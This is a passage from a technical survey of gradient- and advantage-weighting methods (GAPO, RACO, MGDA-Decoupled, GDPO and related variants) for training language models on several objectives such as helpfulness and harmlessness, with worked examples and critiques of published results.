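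The result depends on which errors the set includes. If every safety score might be too high by up to 1 point, then in the worst case all of them are too high by 1, and the robust method is equivalent to raising the limit by 1. Covering reply D with the same allowance for every score would take 10 points. That would raise the limit to 14, which no reply could meet because the scale ends at 10. A set that allows large errors only on replies with misleading warnings would keep the problem solvable, but the developer would have to know beforehand that such replies can receive inaccurate scores.

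## Combining preference gradients in language models

Unlike Safe RLHF, three newer methods need no limit on harm. They adapt MGDA or CAGrad to language models and aim to improve all the objectives together. GAPO (gradient-adaptive policy optimisation) combines the gradients from two reward models during PPO training. RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives) and MGDA-Decoupled combine the gradients of DPO losses, so they need only preference pairs.

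### GAPO

MGDA improves every objective that has a positive weight at the same rate. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li and colleagues object that this holds back an objective with far to go when another is nearly finished. GAPO therefore rescales each gradient before solving MGDA's problem:

$$\tilde g_i=\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p},\qquad \min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i\tilde g_i\Big\|^2,\qquad d=\sum_i\alpha_i\tilde g_i,$$

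where the $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1, and $p$ is 1 or 2. The step $d$ has the same inner product with every rescaled gradient whose weight is positive. Undoing the rescaling multiplies that inner product by $\|g_i\|^p$, so objective $i$ improves at a rate proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$. If one gradient is ten times as long as another, its objective improves ten times as fast with $p=1$ and a hundred times as fast with $p=2$.

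For the running gradients $g_1=(4,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$, steps of length 1 give these rates:

| Method | Step | Rate for objective 1 | Rate for objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | (0.20, 0.98) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | (0.38, 0.92) | 1.53 | 0.54 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | (0.55, 0.83) | 2.22 | 0.28 |

With two objectives and $p=1$, GAPO averages the two unit gradients. Both rescaled gradients have length 1, and the shortest convex combination of two vectors of equal length is their midpoint, so MGDA weights them equally. With three or more objectives, or with $p=2$, MGDA's weights depend on the gradients.

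Li and colleagues prove that $d$ is a common improvement direction whenever the parameters are not Pareto stationary, and they derive the rates above for very small steps. Results of this kind can support convergence to Pareto stationary parameters, but a policy with such parameters may be dominated. The theorems therefore do not establish the paper's claim that GAPO converges towards a Pareto optimal solution.

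The implementation weakens even the single-step guarantee. To save memory, GAPO computes its weights from the gradients of the network's last layer only. Suppose the full gradients are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, −1), and the first two coordinates belong to the last layer. The last-layer gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), do not conflict, so GAPO weights them equally. The resulting full step, (0.5, 0.5, 1), harms objective 2 at a rate of 0.5, although other steps would improve both objectives.

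The paper's appendix also gives a different update from the one in the theorem, applying the weights $\alpha_i$ to the original losses without dividing the gradients by their lengths. With two objectives and $p=1$, that update would be an equally weighted sum. In the running example it would be (1.5, 0.5), which harms objective 2.

### GAPO's results on Mistral-7B

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on that dataset and on HH-RLHF. They used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF for training and most of the evaluation, and defined harmlessness as the negative of the cost. "Fast RL" in the table is an earlier method that shifts the weights between rewards during training.

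| Method | Helpfulness (PKU) | Harmlessness (PKU) | Harmless replies (PKU) | Helpfulness (HH) | Harmlessness (HH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 80% | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both objectives in both datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, most of the gain with $p=1$ was in harmlessness, and helpfulness was only 0.14 points higher. The scores have no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether that difference would appear in another training run.

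The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative. Li and colleagues required an average cost of at most zero, which corresponds to a harmlessness score of at least 0. The starting model already scored 1.78, so the constraint did not require Safe RLHF to make it safer. They suspect that the multiplier therefore fell quickly and left harmlessness with too little weight.

They then rank the methods by the average of the two scores, which counts every additional point of harmlessness as a gain. Safe RLHF is designed to ignore safety beyond the limit, so this is a poor test of it. A fairer test would set the limit near 7.9, GAPO's harmlessness score, and compare helpfulness. But Safe RLHF's helpfulness score of 5.02 is harder to explain, because training for helpfulness alone reached 9.52 and such a loose limit should have left room for a higher score.

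In a separate evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge, using 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness, GAPO with $p=1$ again beat Safe RLHF and came close to the models trained for one objective alone. Its advantage over $p=2$ was clearer than under the reward models. With 83 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so this evaluation can confirm large differences but not small ones.

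### Adding preference weights to GAPO

P-GAPO is a version for users who want an unequal balance. It drops MGDA and takes a weighted sum of the unit gradients:

$$d=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the preference weights. This step need not improve every objective. In the running example, the unit gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the step is

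$$0.9\,(1,0)+0.1\,(-0.71,0.71)\approx(0.83,0.07).$$

It improves objective 1 at a rate of 3.3 and harms objective 2 at a rate of 0.76. At this angle between the gradients, both objectives improve only if the weight on objective 1 is between about 0.41 and 0.59. A user with a strong preference may accept some harm to the other objective, but GAPO's theorem does not cover P-GAPO.

P-GAPO also has trouble stopping at a compromise when there are two objectives with exact gradients and unequal weights. The two weighted unit gradients have lengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so their sum is never shorter than $|\lambda_1-\lambda_2|$ unless one of the original gradients is zero. In the model that chooses only between replies A and B, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness would keep pushing the policy towards always giving A, and a weight of 0.9 would do so faster.

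Noise softens this effect because a gradient estimated from a small batch has some length even where the true gradient is close to zero. Dividing by the length therefore no longer makes a weak gradient as strong as a steep one. Training also stops after a fixed number of steps, here two passes through the data. The noise and the limit on steps probably both help explain why P-GAPO produced a range of trade-offs in practice.

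Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO with PPO on a weighted sum of the rewards, using helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO usually did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both dominated Rewarded Soups, which averaged the parameters of the single-reward models described earlier. Each of those models did very badly on the objective it was not trained on.

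These are the most relevant comparisons with a weighted sum, but they leave out equal weights. GAPO with $p=1$ averages two unit gradients, so the obvious baseline is the same PPO training on the plain average of the two rewards. Without it, the experiment cannot show how much the normalisation contributed.

### RACO

RACO starts from weighted DPO, which minimises $\sum_iw_i\mathcal L_i$, where $\mathcal L_i$ is the DPO loss for objective $i$. Chen and colleagues argue that this can favour one objective even when a better update direction would improve both. They apply CAGrad, but centre it on the user's weighted gradient instead of the plain average, and they limit how far its correction can depart from the user's weights.

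Let $g_i=-\nabla\mathcal L_i$ be the direction in which loss $i$ falls fastest. After sampling a batch of preference pairs, RACO takes these steps:

1. It computes the weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_iw_ig_i$.
2. It finds correction weights $p_i$, non-negative and summing to 1, that minimise $G_p\cdot g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p=\sum_ip_ig_i$. This is CAGrad's dual problem.
3. It clips each correction weight to the user's weight, $\tilde p_i=\min\{p_i,w_i\}$, and forms $\tilde G=\sum_i\tilde p_ig_i$.
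4. It updates the model along

$$d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}.$$

If $\tilde G$ is zero, RACO uses $g_0$ alone. The constant $c$ is between 0 and 1, and $c=0$ gives weighted DPO. For two objectives, the second step has a closed-form solution.

Only the direction of $\tilde G$ matters, because the last step divides by its length. Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and CAGrad's correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7. Clipping changes the correction weights to 0.3 and 0.2, so objective 1's share of the correction rises from 30% to 60%, closer to the 80% the user requested.

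Clipping has no effect when the correction uses only one objective's gradient. If CAGrad's weights are 0 and 1, clipping changes them to 0 and 0.2, and dividing by the length restores the same correction. Clipping therefore fails to limit the correction when CAGrad gives all the weight to the less important objective. It also has no effect if the correction weights already equal the user's weights or if the two gradients lie on the same line.

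The running example falls into the first of these cases. With user weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted gradient is (3.0, 0.2), which harms objective 2 at a rate of 2.8. CAGrad puts the entire correction on objective 2 for any permitted value of $c$, so RACO and CAGrad take the same step. With $c=0.4$, that step is about (2.15, 1.05), which still harms objective 2, but at a rate of 1.1.

### What RACO's theorems promise

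Let $\mathcal L_w=\sum_iw_i\mathcal L_i$ be the weighted loss, and let $m_T$ be the length of its shortest gradient during the first $T$ updates from the starting parameters $\theta_0$. For smooth losses, exact gradients and a small enough step size $\eta$, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$m_T^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-c^2}\cdot\frac{\mathcal L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta T}.$$

Any limit point is therefore a stationary point of the weighted DPO loss, and hence Pareto stationary. Weighted DPO has the same kind of endpoint, so the theorem does not show that RACO can reach trade-offs that weighted DPO cannot. RACO may take a better path, and in a non-convex problem a different path can lead to a different stationary point. But the bound, like CAGrad's, is best at $c=0$. At $c=0.8$, reaching the same bound takes about 2.8 times as many updates as at $c=0$.

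The weighted loss can already express many compromises. Take a preference pair that the two objectives label in opposite ways, and let $z$ be $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios in favour of objective 1's preferred reply. The pair's contribution to the weighted loss is

$$-w_1\log\sigma(z)-w_2\log\sigma(-z),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(z)=w_1$. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore ask the model for an 80% implied preference for objective 1's choice, and changing the weights moves that target smoothly. RACO has the same target on such a pair.

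A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss from one step is at least as large with clipping as without it, and strictly larger whenever clipping changes the direction of the correction. The theorem compares RACO with unclipped CAGrad, but does not establish how either would compare with ordinary gradient descent over a whole training run.

Their own toy problem shows why that matters. It has two prompts on which the objectives always disagree, and weights of 0.05 and 0.95:

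| Method | Steps | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted gradient descent | 1 | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad | 1 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Clipped CAGrad | 1 | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted gradient descent | 100 | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 100 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Clipped CAGrad | 100 | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

After one step, clipped CAGrad had the lowest weighted loss, but only unclipped CAGrad had improved both objectives. The clipped correction pointed almost exactly along the weighted gradient, so it mainly lengthened the step. Raising the learning rate of ordinary gradient descent would have had much the same effect. After 100 steps, gradient descent had the lowest weighted loss.

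Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover the noisy batches used in practice. A proof for noisy gradients would also have to account for clipping, which can turn noise in the gradients into changes in the correction. They do not show how many preference pairs a developer needs.

### RACO's summarisation experiments

The first experiments used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human annotators had marked the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one automatically counted as more concise. In 60% of the pairs, the annotators had chosen the longer summary, so the two objectives conflicted. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with five weightings of the two objectives. They compared RACO with weighted DPO and with AMoPO, a 2025 method that also works without reward models and sets the balance between objectives from the model's confidence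 in its outputs.

The evaluation used 2,000 held-out pairs and measured a margin for each objective, the average of $\sigma(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x))$. At unequal weights, weighted DPO and AMoPO generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best Pareto front on both models.

If the objectives prefer different summaries, one margin is $\sigma(u)$ and the other is $\sigma(-u)$. These always add up to 1, so no method can raise the total on such a pair. RACO's simultaneous gains must therefore include better performance on the remaining pairs, in which the better summary is also the shorter one. Learning these pairs well is useful, but it does not resolve the direct conflicts.

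Another summarisation test used quality and faithfulness to the original post as objectives. Two small judge models scored new summaries of 2,000 posts. RACO again had the better Pareto front, with the largest advantage at the most unequal weights. These scores are more direct evidence about generated text, although the quality judge was built on GPT-2, a 2019 model.

The clipping ablation used the quality and conciseness task. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, unclipped CAGrad gave the less important objective a large correction weight, and clipping improved the margins on both objectives. Across the five settings, clipping helped most at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and made little difference at 0.5. So the corrections in real training were often mixed enough for clipping to matter, unlike in the running example.

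Results changed little when $c$ varied between 0.35 and 0.45 on Qwen3-4B. Larger values slightly improved quality but made summaries longer. However, the researchers chose different values for different models, from 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models to 0.8 for the base models. A developer would have to include the search for $c$ in RACO's training budget, since weighted DPO has no such setting.

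### RACO on BeaverTails

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness, using BeaverTails preference data with instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They first fine-tuned the base models on example answers. When reward and cost models from the BeaverTails project scored the replies, RACO generally offered a better trade-off than weighted DPO and AMoPO. At high harmlessness weights, its replies were slightly less harmless but much more helpful.

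GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's replies with those of the baselines, under instructions to put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO's win rates ranged from 53% to 77% across all eight comparisons. With equal weights, they ranged from 47% to 71%, and three of the eight were below 50%. In one comparison with a high harmlessness weight, RACO's win rate was 43%.

The evaluation followed the Safe RLHF procedure, and the reported percentages are consistent with its set of 83 prompts. With that many prompts, 53% is indistinguishable from an even split, but 77% is clearly better. The results still suggest that RACO improves safety mainly at high helpfulness weights, where weighted DPO gives harmlessness little influence.

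In one example, models trained from the base version of Gemma3-4B with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness responded to a user who planned to break an annoying person's bicycle brakes. AMoPO's model called it a "great plan", the weighted DPO model gave muddled advice against it, and RACO's model told the user not to do it because it was illegal. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the method, so it is weak evidence of how often such differences occur.

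### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, try to give more weight to objectives that are further from their best values. Each objective's gradient is divided by its current DPO loss before the method solves for the weights, but the update applies those weights to the original gradients:

$$c=\arg\min_{c}\Big\|\sum_ic_i\,\frac{g_i}{\mathcal L_i}\Big\|,\qquad d=\sum_ic_ig_i,$$

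where the $c_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. An objective with a high loss and a short gradient gets a large weight. The reasoning is that the loss divided by the gradient's length gives a rough estimate of the distance to the optimum. That estimate assumes that the lowest possible loss is zero, which noisy or contradictory preference labels can rule out.

The paper describes the method as finding a shared descent direction, but this is guaranteed only if the losses are equal. Suppose that the running gradients belong to losses of 2 and 1. The divided gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 1), so the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Applied to the original gradients, they give

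$$0.4\,(4,0)+0.6\,(-1,1)=(1.0,0.6),$$

which improves objective 1 at a rate of 4 but harms objective 2 at a rate of 0.4. Applying the same weights to the divided gradients would give (0.2, 0.6), which improves both. For these two gradients, the actual step improves both objectives only if loss 1 is between about 0.85 and 1.56 times loss 2.

Every DPO loss starts at $\log2$, so MGDA-Decoupled is initially the same as ordinary MGDA, and the problem appears only if the losses become unequal while the gradients conflict.

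The mismatch has a second effect when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. MGDA would stop there, but MGDA-Decoupled keeps reducing the larger loss, even though this increases the smaller one, and can stop only when the two are equal. On a pair with opposite labels under the two objectives, it would settle at an implied preference of 50%. This may suit a developer who wants to protect the worst-off objective, but the method favors equal losses and does not guarantee that both objectives improve.

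Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the method on a two-parameter problem with a shared optimum. The losses started at about 2.1 and 2.2, but the second gradient was about eight times as long as the first. The table gives the number of steps that each method took to come within 0.01 of the optimum:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| MGDA with unit gradients | 319 |
| Group DRO | 823 |
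| Equal weights | 1,201 |
| MGDA | did not converge |

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is a 2019 method that gradually moves weight towards objectives with high losses. At each step, it multiplies weight $i$ by $e^{\eta\mathcal L_i}$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two losses stay at 0.7 and 0.5 and $\eta=0.1$, equal weights become about 0.88 and 0.12 after 100 steps. Like the Tchebycheff game described earlier, it adjusts the weights based on the losses, regardless of whether the gradients conflict.

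The toy problem suits MGDA-Decoupled because both losses can reach zero at the same point. It shows that the method can handle very unequal gradients, but it contains no trade-off like the one between helpfulness and safety.

### UltraFeedback results

The main experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four replies scored from 1 to 5 for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. The researchers built preference pairs for each objective from replies with different scores, then trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for one pass through the data. The trained models replied to about 15,000 test prompts, and GPT-4o compared each reply with the highest-scoring reply in the dataset for that prompt.

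The table gives overall net win rates, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. "Summed scores" means ordinary DPO on pairs chosen by the total of the four scores.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| Summed scores | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| Group DRO | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA with unit gradients | 14.4 | −60.1 |
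| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled came first on both models, but it beat equal weights by only 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen. It also beat equal weights on each objective, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues call this "strict dominance" and take it as evidence that the method got closer to the Pareto front.

Their significance tests do not support that comparison, because they compare each method only with the starting model. On Gemma, only MGDA-Decoupled improved significantly overall, but this does not show that it differs significantly from the other methods. On Qwen, every trained model improved significantly.

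With 15,000 prompts and independent verdicts, the difference between two net win rates on Gemma would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. Using the same prompts for both models probably reduces this error, so the 1.2-point lead might be statistically significant in a direct test. That test still wouldn't account for variation between training runs.

The results also conflict with the broader claim, in the abstract of *MGDA-Decoupled*, that methods using gradient geometry have the highest win rates overall and on each objective. Group DRO, which does not use gradient geometry, was best on honesty for Gemma. MGDA with unit gradients had the worst overall score of the five trained Gemma models, and matched equal weights on Qwen.

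That result is also relevant to GAPO, because this variant uses GAPO's $p=1$ normalisation with DPO in place of PPO. GAPO's large advantage over MGDA on Mistral-7B therefore does not show that normalised gradients will beat a plain average. The two experiments used different objectives and training methods, so the result of one may not hold in the other's setting.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest several reasons for the small gains. The starting models had already been through instruction tuning, the four objectives share the same replies, and honesty often agrees with truthfulness. They also used a strong KL setting, $\beta=0.5$, because lower values made training unstable. This pulls the model towards the reference model, which can make the gradients more alike. They expect larger gains when objectives conflict more, but they didn't test helpfulness against harmlessness.

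### Comparing costs and tests

The three sets of experiments differ in almost every choice that affects cost or difficulty:

| | GAPO | RACO | MGDA-Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 7 billion parameters | 8 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Objectives trained together | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Training signal | reward and cost models | preference pairs | preference pairs |
| Gradients used for the weights | last layer | whole model | whole model |
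| Language model judge | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
| Weighted-sum baseline | four unequal settings | five settings | equal weights only |

Storing whole-model gradients takes a lot of memory. At two bytes per number, the two gradients for RACO's 8-billion-parameter model take 32 gigabytes, and the four for MGDA-Decoupled's largest model take about 21. GAPO avoids most of this storage, but its guarantee no longer covers the whole model. It also must sample replies and run the reward and cost models during training, whereas the other two methods train on a fixed dataset.

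Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that solving for the weights took negligible computation with four objectives, although the number of inner products between gradients grows quadratically with the number of objectives.

RACO has the strongest evidence of outperforming a tuned weighted sum, since the comparison covers five weight settings and several model families, and RACO did better on both held-out pairs and generated replies. The best evidence for GAPO is its improvement over MGDA. MGDA-Decoupled's advantage over equal weights is small enough that repeated training runs are needed to confirm it. The largest model in any of these tests has 8 billion parameters, and only the MGDA-Decoupled experiment trained on more than two objectives at once.

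## Reward scale, normalisation and effective weights

Under GRPO, two rewards with equal weights usually influence training unequally, because a reward's influence also depends on how much its scores vary between replies to the same prompt and on how the algorithm normalises them. GAPO rescales gradients to deal with a similar problem. The methods in this section rescale rewards or advantages instead, so they need only one backward pass per update.

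### How GRPO changes the stated weights

Take one group of replies to a prompt. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of reward $i$ across the group, and let $A_i$ be the advantage that a reply would get from reward $i$ alone. The reply's score on that reward differs from the group's average by $\sigma_iA_i$, so applying GRPO to the weighted sum gives

$$A_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\sigma_i\,A_i}{\sigma_{\mathrm{sum}}},$$

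where $\sigma_{\mathrm{sum}}$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. The effective weight of reward $i$ is therefore proportional to $w_i\sigma_i$. If scores for correctness have a standard deviation of 1.5 and scores for format have one of 0.5, equal stated weights give correctness three times the influence.

*Two is better than one* (2026) describes this effect and tests a remedy on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy peaked early and then drifted down when the researchers added two rewards at their original scales. When they normalised each reward separately, accuracy stayed at its peak of 73.0% on a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

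The denominator can also cancel a weight completely. If all eight replies to a hard problem are wrong and half are within a length limit, only the length reward varies, so its weight multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The short replies get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, whether the weight on length is 1 or 0.1.

Effective weights also change when rewards depend on one another. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write programs using seven rewards, including 0.05 for valid syntax and 0.60 for passing every test. A program with a syntax error can't compile, run or pass any tests, so correcting that one error can raise the total reward by 0.95.

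### Normalising each reward first

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) criticises GRPO for giving different combinations of rewards the same advantages. With two replies and two pass/fail rewards, the totals are (0, 1) if the first reply fails both and the second passes one. They are (0, 2) if the first still fails both and the second passes both. GRPO divides by the spread of the totals, so the advantages are (−1, +1) in both cases.

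Their method, *group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation* (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_{\mathrm{GDPO}}=\sum_i w_iA_i.$$

The totals (0, 1) still give (−1, +1), but (0, 2) now gives (−2, +2) because the second reply scores higher on both rewards. Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which gives magnitudes of 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2. GDPO then normalises the results again across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards.

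Normalising each reward separately can still give replies with equal totals the same advantage. In the earlier example with totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, one of the replies with a total of 1 is correct but badly formatted, and the other is wrong but well formatted. Each reward has two passes and two failures, so both replies get $1-1=0$ under GDPO, as they do under GRPO. GDPO gives them different advantages only if the two rewards have different standard deviations.

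Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on three tasks. In the first, small Qwen2.5 models learned tool calling, which means choosing a software function and filling in its arguments. In the second, three reasoning models learned to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. In the third, DeepSeek-R1-7B learned to write programs and was rewarded for passing tests, staying within a length limit and avoiding crashes. The table gives some of the results as percentages. AIME is a competition for strong school students, and CodeContests is a set of programming problems.

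| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| | too long | 83.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| | programs with bugs | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

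The tool-calling results are averages over five training runs. The gains were smaller on the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 points for format.

In mathematics, GDPO kept more replies within the length limit than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of them, tied in one and was less accurate in four. On AIME, training with either method shortened replies but made all three models less accurate.

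Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This gives groups with total rewards (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, tool-calling accuracy was 29.3%, but no reply had the correct format. They attribute the failure to instability. The reward scales may have contributed, because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When only format varies within a group, GRPO's division scales the advantages up to unit standard deviation, but without the division they stay small.

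### The cost of dividing by a small spread

For a pass/fail reward that a share $p$ of the replies pass, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages on that reward are therefore

$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

The rarer outcome gets the normalised advantage with the larger absolute value. If four of eight replies pass, each passing reply gets +1 and each failing reply −1. If only one passes, it gets about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If only one fails, it gets about −2.65.

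GRPO with a single reward has the same property, but GDPO applies it to every reward separately, and this can change which replies the model learns from. Suppose one of eight replies is correct and four are well formatted. A correct but badly formatted reply gets $2.65-1=1.65$, while a wrong but well formatted one gets $-0.38+1=0.62$. If four replies are correct and only one is well formatted, these two scores swap, even though the developer's weights and priorities are the same.

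Giving a rare correct answer a large weight may be useful, but the formula gives a rare accident the same weight, which is less useful. With graded rewards, two replies that a judge model scores at 0.80 and 0.81 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as replies scored at 0 and 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given level of noise, the squared error of GRPO's normalised gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound.

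*TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, so groups with little variation no longer count as much as groups with a lot. If the batch standard deviation is 0.5, a lone success among eight replies gets an advantage of 1.75 instead of 2.65.

### Tests by other researchers

Results from other groups range from clear gains for GDPO to complete failures:

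- In tests by Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from GRPO's 48.5% to 50.4% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and correct formatting from 81% to 97%.
- Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report an average accuracy gain of 2% over GRPO on questions about images.
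- In the programming experiments by Hu and colleagues, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other at three model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points better at the largest, 7 billion parameters.
- Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, trained a model to improve some properties of a molecule while preserving others. Its success rate was 33.7% before reinforcement learning, 24.2% after GRPO on the average score and 9.5% after GDPO with a plain sum.
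- Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, found that GDPO reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics accuracy from 25.8% to 13.4%, although 98% of its replies met the length limit.

Separate normalisation alone probably doesn't explain the last result. Jiang and colleagues also tested a plain weighted sum of separately normalised advantages, which reached 38.8%, about the same as GRPO on summed rewards. They describe GDPO as this method plus normalisation over the batch. The batch step can magnify rare events a second time. If 5% of replies have an advantage of +1 or −1 and the rest have zero, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.22, and dividing by it scales the nonzero advantages to about ±4.5. But Liu and colleagues found that some of their runs failed to converge without this step, so removing it isn't a safe general fix.

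Gao and colleagues fixed both methods by combining the properties differently. For GDPO, they replaced the sum with a smooth minimum, $-\log\sum_i e^{-A_i}$. A plain sum rates a molecule with advantages of (2, −2) the same as one with (0, 0), but the smooth minimum gives them −2.0 and −0.7. The success rate rose to 37.3%, and to 47.0% when they also put the property scores on a common scale. GRPO with a geometric mean and the same scaling reached 48.9%. For this task, penalising molecules with one bad property mattered much more than the choice between GRPO and GDPO.

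### Proposed amendments

Jiang and colleagues' method, DVAO, multiplies each reward's weight by that reward's spread $\sigma_i$ in the group. The effective weights are then $w_i\sigma_i$, as with a summed reward, and only the denominator differs from GRPO's. Hu and colleagues also keep the summed reward in the numerator, but their denominator depends on the correlations $\rho_{ij}$ between the rewards and not on the rewards' scales.

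Neither DVAO nor CorrGRPO distinguishes the pair of totals (0, 1) from the pair (0, 2). DVAO gives both pairs advantages of ±1, and CorrGRPO gives both ±0.5. Both methods still beat GDPO in their own papers' experiments, and DVAO reached 42.2% on the mathematics test where GDPO fell to 13.4%. So the identical advantages that motivated GDPO may not be what limits GRPO's performance.

Two other variants of GDPO keep its separate normalisation but change the weights. Zheng and colleagues point out that a reward has no influence in a group where every reply gets the same score. With groups of four, a pass/fail reward varies in 88% of groups if half of all replies pass, but in only 19% if 5% pass. Their method, DARA, multiplies the rarer reward's advantages by the square root of the ratio between these shares, here about 2.2, up to a cap. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and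 colleagues, 2026) reduces a reward's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. In the table, $\pi_i$ is the share of groups in which reward $i$ varies, $s_i$ is its average score as a fraction of the possible range, and $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants.

| Method | Weight on $A_i$, before any normalisation over the batch |
|---|---|
| GRPO | $w_i\sigma_i/\sigma_{\mathrm{sum}}$ |
| GDPO | $w_i$ |
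| DVAO | $w_i\sigma_i/\sum_jw_j\sigma_j$ |
| CorrGRPO | $w_i\sigma_i/\sqrt{\sum_{j,l}\rho_{jl}}$ |
| DARA | $\min\{c,\sqrt{\pi_{\max}/\pi_i}\}$ |
| SA-MRPO (Wang and colleagues) | $w_i(1-s_i)^\gamma$ |

DARA and SA-MRPO adjust the weight in opposite directions when the model already earns a reward on most replies. If 95% of replies pass, the reward varies within few groups, so DARA increases its weight, whereas SA-MRPO with $\gamma=1$ multiplies the weight by 0.05. Increasing the weight may help to remove the last failures, while reducing it leaves more of the update for harder rewards.

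The gain from DARA was mainly in speed. On tool calling, the median format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. By the end of training, the DARA version that amplifies both positive and negative advantages beat GDPO's accuracy by only 0.8 points on the smaller model and 0.5 on the larger.

Advantages of opposite sign can also cancel. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, discard replies on which the rewards disagree, and report gains over GRPO and GDPO on tool calling and on helpfulness and safety. The strict version discards any reply that is above average on one reward and below average on another. In the group with one correct but untidy reply, it would discard the only correct answer. A softer version keeps a reply if enough of its advantage remains after cancellation. When Zheng and colleagues tried the strict version, its accuracy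 was within 0.3 points of GDPO's at both model sizes.

### Why an easy reward can win

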